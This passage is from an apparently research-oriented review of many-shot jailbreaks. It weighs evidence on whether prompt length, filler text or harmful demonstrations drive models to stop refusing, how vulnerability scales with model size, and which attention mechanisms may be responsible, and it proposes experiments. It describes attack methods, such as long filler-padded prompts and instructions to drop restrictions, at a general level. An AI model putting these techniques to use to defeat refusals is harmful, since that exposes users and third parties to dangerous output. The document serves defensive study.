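Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, concluded almost the opposite. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length mattered more than anything else about the examples. Prompts of the same length succeeded about as often with many short demonstrations as with fewer long ones. The topic made little difference. Harmless exchanges, ordinary prose and even meaningless text worked about as well as harmful exchanges, and often better in the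 Llama models.

This is the best behavioural evidence that a model can stop refusing without seeing any harmful examples, but it doesn't look much like passive dilution. Under dilution, compliance should rise steadily as filler is added, because the harmful request's share of attention can only fall. Instead, the success rate peaked early, at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, then declined, and rose sharply again near the maximum length. With continuous prose in place of exchanges, the early peak came at around 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

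Several differences in method could reconcile these results with the others. Most importantly, every prompt in the main experiments began with an instruction for the model to drop its restrictions. That instruction stated the task, so the model didn't have to learn it from the examples. Filler might then help by weakening refusal, or by making the conflict between the instruction and the model's training harder to resolve. When Kim and colleagues used an ordinary instruction to be helpful, the models mostly resisted harmful demonstrations, except near the maximum length.

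The prompts also differed in length. The sharp rise came near 131,072 tokens, these models' context limit. When Dai and Patel varied the harmful proportion, they used at most 128 demonstrations of 2,000 characters, or roughly 64,000 tokens at four characters per token. Models may follow the content of the examples over most of their context range and then break down near its end, in which case both findings would be correct, but for different lengths.

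The choice of requests also affects whether harmless text can lower compliance. Kim and colleagues kept 50 requests that the models refused when given an ordinary instruction and no examples. Compliance therefore started at zero, and any disturbance could only raise it. Llama answered many of Dai and Patel's requests without any examples, so harmless text could lower the rate.

Finally, safety training may have changed how these models respond to harmful examples. Before its instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B was more affected by harmful examples than by harmless ones, as the task hypothesis predicts. Afterwards, it resisted harmful examples better than before and harmless ones worse. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaks, so the model might recognise a long run of harmful exchanges and become more careful, which harmless text wouldn't cause it to do. That would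 also explain why harmful content appeared not to matter, since the added caution could cancel out its effect as an example. Kim and colleagues suggest that topic variety didn't help because they took their examples from public datasets, which the models may have seen in training, whereas Anthropic's team generated new ones.

Researchers could test these explanations directly on Llama 3.1 8B, which is in both sets of experiments. The main experiments in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* combine neutral filler with the instruction to drop restrictions, while Dai and Patel's use harmless conversations but no neutral text. The missing condition is neutral text with an ordinary instruction, at every length from a few hundred tokens to the maximum.

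## Is the effect steeper in larger models, and what would that show?

Anil and colleagues found that harmful demonstrations worked faster on larger models. This could help us choose between the two hypotheses. Larger models tend to be better at learning from examples, so we would expect this trend under the task hypothesis, while passive dilution gives no obvious reason for it. However, in an older family of models in the same paper, size did not affect the speed of learning on two tasks.

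### The Claude 2.0 family

Anil and colleagues fitted a separate power law to each of five models from the Claude 2.0 family, which had different numbers of parameters and had all been through reinforcement learning. The larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful reply.

Even a modest difference in the exponent greatly changes the number of demonstrations needed. With C = 8 and no floor, reaching a negative log-likelihood of 1 takes 64 demonstrations if the exponent is 0.5, 181 if it is 0.4 and 4,096 if it is 0.25. If a larger model has an exponent of 0.5 and a smaller one 0.4, safety training would have to raise the larger model's C from 8 to about 13.5 for both to require 181 demonstrations. Anil and colleagues therefore expect larger models to be more susceptible unless developers find a way to block the jailbreak.

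The paper labels model sizes only from "tiny" to "huge", so outsiders can't work out how fast the exponent grows with the number of parameters. The trend also doesn't seem specific to harm, since Anil and colleagues say larger models learn faster from examples on many tasks.

### One exponent for every size?

The older family, which an appendix describes, had up to 52 billion parameters. Here Anil and colleagues tried to describe all the sizes with one formula, a "double scaling law" for n demonstrations and N parameters:

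NLL(n, N) = C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K(N)

The first term is the bounded power law from earlier, with the same C, n_c and α for every model. Only the floor K depends on size. Under this law, a given set of demonstrations lowers the negative log-likelihood (NLL) by the same amount in a small model as in a large one, and the large model has a lower NLL for any number of demonstrations.

The law fitted two harmless datasets well: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It didn't fit the yes-or-no questions about psychopathy. The bounded power law still fitted those, but only with separate parameters for each model size.

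The two families may disagree less than they seem to, because a lower floor can look like a larger exponent. In the table, both models follow 4n^(−0.5) + K, so they have the same exponent and differ only in the floor, K.

| Demonstrations | NLL of smaller model, K = 2 | NLL of larger model, K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Both values fall by 3.5, but the larger model's falls by a factor of 4.5 and the smaller model's by a factor of 2.4. A straight line between the end points on logarithmic axes would give an exponent of 0.36 for the larger model and 0.21 for the smaller. So if the fits for the Claude 2.0 family left out the floor or estimated it badly, the larger models could have appeared to learn faster when they didn't.

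The constant n_c can mislead in the same way. With no floor, the slope of the bounded law on logarithmic axes is

local exponent = α × n/(n + n_c)

With α = 0.5 and 30 demonstrations, the slope is 0.375 if n_c is 10 and only 0.125 if n_c is 90. Two models with the same α can therefore have different slopes over the same range of prompts. Jailbreaks that work by repeated sampling have a related problem. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a local exponent that rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of settling. Exponents may be more stable for many-shot curves, but they can be compared safely only if the fits cover the same range and treat the floor in the same way.

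The fits for Claude 2.0 therefore show that harmful replies became probable after fewer examples in larger models of one family, but they are weaker evidence that the exponent itself grows. The joint law fits two harmless tasks with a single exponent, which doesn't establish that the exponent is the same for harmful compliance. The law's failure on the psychopathy test could be due to a change in C or n_c rather than an exponent that grows with size.

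Answer length may explain why the joint law worked on only some tasks. The negative log-likelihoods ran from about 70 to 170 on GSM8K, where the answer is a whole worked solution, but were mostly below 1 on the psychopathy test, where the answer is a single word. Much of the total for a long answer comes from its exact wording, which a larger model predicts better with or without demonstrations, and this would appear as a lower floor. A yes-or-no answer has almost no wording to predict, so any effect of model size has to appear elsewhere in the formula.

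### Size comparisons since 2025

Non-exhaustive searches up to December 2026 found no repeat of the log-likelihood comparison within a newer model family, and no developer's report that breaks down many-shot robustness by model size. Developers may have such figures unpublished.

The closest newer evidence, from Kim and colleagues, suggests that prompt length explains the effect. When they filled prompts with meaningless text, the larger Llama models were more vulnerable than the smaller ones. With ordinary prose as filler, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was vulnerable only near its maximum length, while the other models, including its 72-billion-parameter version, already had a weak point at a few thousand tokens.

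Dilution, unlike the task hypothesis, could explain this apparent size effect. But the prompts also began with an instruction to drop all restrictions, and larger models may be better at following it. Kim and colleagues measured success rates, which rose and fell as the prompts grew, so their results don't give an exponent to compare with Claude's either.

Arora and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, but mainly to compare how well the four formulas fit. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, the formulas' average errors were all between 8.8% and 9.1%. Arora and colleagues left out the last 10% of each model's context window because many models deteriorated there. Kim and colleagues found their sharpest rise in harmful compliance in that region, so part of that rise may come from general deterioration.

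Comparisons between model families are weak evidence about the effect of size, because safety training differs so much between them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to many-shot prompts about six times as often as GPT-4o, which is almost certainly much larger. Harmful demonstrations had hardly any effect on GPT-OSS-20B, probably because of its training. Models are also trained to handle different context lengths. Llama 2 70B can take only 4,096 tokens, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B can take about 128,000, so a longer prompt can succeed on the smaller model because it fits.

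Other kinds of jailbreak don't show a consistent trend with model size either. *JailBound* (2026) reports that mid-sized models were the most vulnerable in three families: Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma (12 billion). In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), average vulnerability fell with size, from 0.784 at 150 million parameters to 0.703 at 300 million and 0.491 at 1 billion. These figures measure how easily a fixed attack succeeds, not how fast a model learns from examples. But they suggest that models of different sizes start from different levels of refusal, which a many-shot comparison has to take into account.

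### Do larger models let examples override what they know?

A many-shot jailbreak is an attempt to make a model follow examples that contradict its training. Researchers, including Halawi and colleagues, have studied a harmless version of this conflict for longer by swapping the labels in classification tasks.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test with 16 examples per label. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the swapped examples would fall below 50% accuracy on a two-way task. Small models mostly stayed at or above chance. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's large models, fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with swapped ones. The most useful comparison is within Google's PaLM family, whose models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and the same training data. The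 larger PaLM models were also better at following swapped labels, and accuracy went as low as 31%.

In a related test that used arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar" as labels, extra examples improved accuracy more in large models than in small ones. This is closer to a difference in learning speed, although accuracy is a different scale from log-likelihood.

Versions of PaLM that Google had trained to follow instructions, however, never fell below chance with swapped labels, even at 540 billion parameters. But they were better than the original models at learning arbitrary labels, so instruction training had apparently strengthened their existing associations without weakening their ability to learn from examples. Anil and colleagues found something similar for safety training, which raised the starting level of the curve but did not change its slope.

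Later work makes the size threshold look less sharp. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with little more than 1 billion parameters learned swapped labels on some tasks. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models learned swapped labels more slowly than arbitrary ones and never fully overcame their original preference, at least within the prompt lengths available.

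*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) concluded that examples with swapped labels could not make eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters override the labels' usual meaning at all. The main measure can't support this conclusion, because it counts only answers that are both correct and in agreement with the swapped examples. A swapped label is always wrong, so the count is zero by definition. The other figures show partial learning. After eight swapped examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave the swapped label in about 52% of its answers on two sets of film reviews, and its accuracy was more than 40 points lower than without examples. After one swapped example, its accuracy was only 5 to 10 points lower.

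The most detailed replication, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), looks inside four base models from the Qwen3 family, using 12 examples per prompt. Gao and Gao ran each prompt with the natural labels and again with the labels swapped. They then added and subtracted the results to separate the part of the model's preference that follows the examples from the part that follows the meaning of the words. The table gives both parts in nats, the units of natural logarithms.

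| Model size | Follows the examples | Follows word meaning | Net preference for the swapped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

Both influences grow with model size, but the influence of the examples grows faster. The smallest model assigns about equal probability to the swapped and natural labels, while the largest assigns the swapped label almost three times the probability of the natural one.

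Gao and Gao also removed attention heads one at a time. "Reader" heads attend to examples in the same class as the new input and copy their labels. The effects of removing each reader head summed to 2.1 nats in the smallest model and 5.9 in the largest. Another group of heads suppressed the influence of word meaning, and their summed effect grew from 1.7 to 4.0 nats. So larger models seem to override prior knowledge partly by copying labels from the examples more strongly and partly by suppressing the influence of word meaning.

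Training the 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions made both influences about 2.5 times as large and left their ratio almost unchanged. Instruction training favoured prior knowledge in PaLM, but this result shows that it doesn't always do so.

This is the best evidence so far that size strengthens the heads that use examples, but it doesn't show a steeper curve. Every prompt had 12 examples, so the results don't measure how the effect grows as examples are added. The readers also copy a label that is already in the prompt, which a model can't do when it has to write a new harmful reply.

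Larger models don't always give more weight to the prompt. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems with a wrong answer in the prompt. Models with about 7 billion parameters adopted it nearly every time, but its influence weakened steadily with size in tests on models from 3 to 32 billion parameters. *In-Context Fixation* (2026), however, found that nonsense labels displaced the right answer in every model and had their strongest effect at 8 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Models may treat a run of consistent examples as a rule to follow but a single wrong answer as a mistake to correct. If so, many-shot jailbreaks should resemble the label experiments more closely.

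### From size to mechanism

The task hypothesis gives a reason to expect a steeper effect in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt found that, among models of up to 7 billion parameters, larger ones rely more on function-vector heads to learn from examples. If those heads also carry harmful compliance, the same demonstrations should produce a stronger compliance signal in a larger model, and fewer should be enough to overcome refusal.

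In the earlier illustration with the start token, compliance overtook refusal at 40 demonstrations when its maximum strength was 1.5 times that of refusal. If its maximum were 2 times that of refusal, it would overtake refusal at 20 demonstrations, and if it were 3 times, it would do so at 10.

But this explains only why larger models need fewer demonstrations. In Anil and colleagues' toy model, the gap between the success rate and its limit shrinks as 1/n however strong the signal is, so stronger heads would leave the exponent at one. The task hypothesis needs a further assumption to explain an exponent that grows with model size, for example that larger models build on earlier demonstrations when they process later ones.

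In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a larger exponent α slows learning because it makes later demonstrations count for less. In the earlier example without steering, raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 would move the crossing point from 36 demonstrations to 1,296. Faster learning in larger models would therefore have to come from a larger evidence coefficient γ or a less negative starting value b. An exponent fitted to log-likelihoods does not directly measure the strength of a model's task-building heads.

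Passive dilution needs an extra assumption to explain why larger models stop refusing after shorter prompts. Larger models might spread their attention more widely, giving the harmful words in the final request less weight relative to everything else. Under the earlier share formula, this lower weight would shorten the prompt needed to overcome refusal but would not make the curve steeper.

A steeper fall in larger models would require them to compensate less for length. If a head raises the weight of the harmful words as L^κ, where L is the number of other tokens, their share in a long prompt is proportional to L^(κ−1). Making the prompt 100 times longer then cuts the share by a factor of 2.5 if κ = 0.8 and by a factor of 10 if κ = 0.5. Larger models would need the lower κ, and so would have to be worse at keeping track of the request in a long prompt. This is possible but would be surprising,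 because larger models otherwise handle long texts better.

Gao and Gao's attention measurements are also evidence against the assumption that weights stay fixed. They fitted a softmax formula with fixed weights to prompts with 12 examples and used it to predict attention in prompts with 18. The formula overestimated attention to the relevant examples in more than 90% of heads. Each head gave nearly constant shares of its attention to the start of the prompt and to the relevant examples as a group, however many there were. One head gave 18% of its attention to six matching examples and 19% to nine.

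This is a problem for the simplest forms of both hypotheses. If the share of attention going to the start of the prompt stays constant, demonstrations can't strengthen a compliance signal by taking attention from there. If heads that respond to harmful requests also keep their shares constant, length alone won't weaken refusal. However, the prompts were short and harmless, and the heads studied attend to examples rather than requests.

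### Other causes of a steeper curve

Larger models may be better at using information from far back in a prompt. Each added demonstration pushes the earliest ones further from the final request, where a large model may still use them but a small one may not. A long prompt would then affect the larger model more, even if both models built equally strong representations from the demonstrations they could still use. Inserting harmless text between the demonstrations and the request would help test this. If this explanation is right, the difference between model sizes should be small in short prompts and grow as the demonstrations move further back.

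Models of different sizes can also differ in their initial preference for refusing. In Arora and colleagues' experiments with small transformers, the larger ones needed more fine-tuning before their fitted prior shifted away from the suppressed behaviours. The same amount of safety training might therefore leave a larger chat model with a weaker initial preference for refusing. But vulnerability fell between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, which suggests the reverse, so the direction may depend on the training. Under an exact power law, the initial preference would change only the intercept. If the curve is flat at first, however, a model that starts closer to complying may leave the flat part sooner and appear to have a larger exponent.

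Larger models may also be better at inferring who is speaking. In the earlier Bayesian example, five demonstrations were enough for a model that assigned each one a likelihood ratio of 4. A model that assigned a ratio of only 1.5 would need 18. This explanation only partly competes with the task hypothesis, since function-vector heads could carry the result of the inference. But under it, the size trend would reflect how well models interpret evidence, and would be little help in identifying which heads are responsible.

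*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers an explanation less favorable to larger models. In its theoretical analysis, small models focus on a task's most important features, while larger ones cover more features and are therefore more easily distracted by noise. Greater sensitivity to misleading examples would then be a side effect of broader attention to the prompt. This would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that meaningless text affected larger models more.

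The choice of measure could also make the effect look steeper in larger models. Anil and colleagues added up the negative log-likelihoods of all the tokens in an answer. A model that had not been trained to refuse wrote their harmful replies, so the demonstrations teach that model's style as well as the willingness to answer. If larger models pick up the style faster, the replies become more probable faster, even if the decision to comply changes at the same rate as in smaller ones. Short answers such as "yes" and "no" mostly avoid this problem.

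Success rates also avoid this problem, but they depend heavily on the starting level. In the earlier example of one-word answers with an exponent of 0.5, going from 16 to 64 demonstrations raised the probability by 23 percentage points when C was 8 and by 12 when C was 16, although both models learned at the same speed. Zhang and colleagues found that an S-shaped logistic curve predicted jailbreak success well on held-out data. On such a curve, one extra unit of evidence raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, but raises a rate of about 2% only to 5%. A large model can therefore look more susceptible on one measure and less so on the other.

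### What would test the argument better?

The size result is only slight evidence for the task hypothesis. Faster learning in larger models is easier to explain if models extract something from the demonstrations, and the label experiments make it plausible that larger models do this more strongly. But better retrieval or better inference about the speaker would produce the same trend without a compact task vector. The only newer comparison of model sizes on long prompts found an effect of filler text, which no theory about learning from demonstrations explains by itself.

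A stronger test would use one family of models with the same architecture, training data and context training at every size. Researchers would give every model the same safety training and keep a copy from before it. They would then compare harmful demonstrations with refusals and neutral text of the same token length, using an ordinary instruction to be helpful. To reduce the influence of style, they could measure the difference in log-probability between a short compliant opening and a short refusal. Steering could bring all the models to the same starting level before the first demonstration.

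The decisive test would be to ablate the function-vector heads in each model and measure the curves again, ablating random heads as a control. If the larger models no longer learn faster, and neutral text has about the same effect at every size, the heads that build task representations are the likely cause. If neutral text alone affects larger models more, the size trend is at least partly an effect of prompt length. If the larger models still learn faster without those heads, another part of the network must be responsible.
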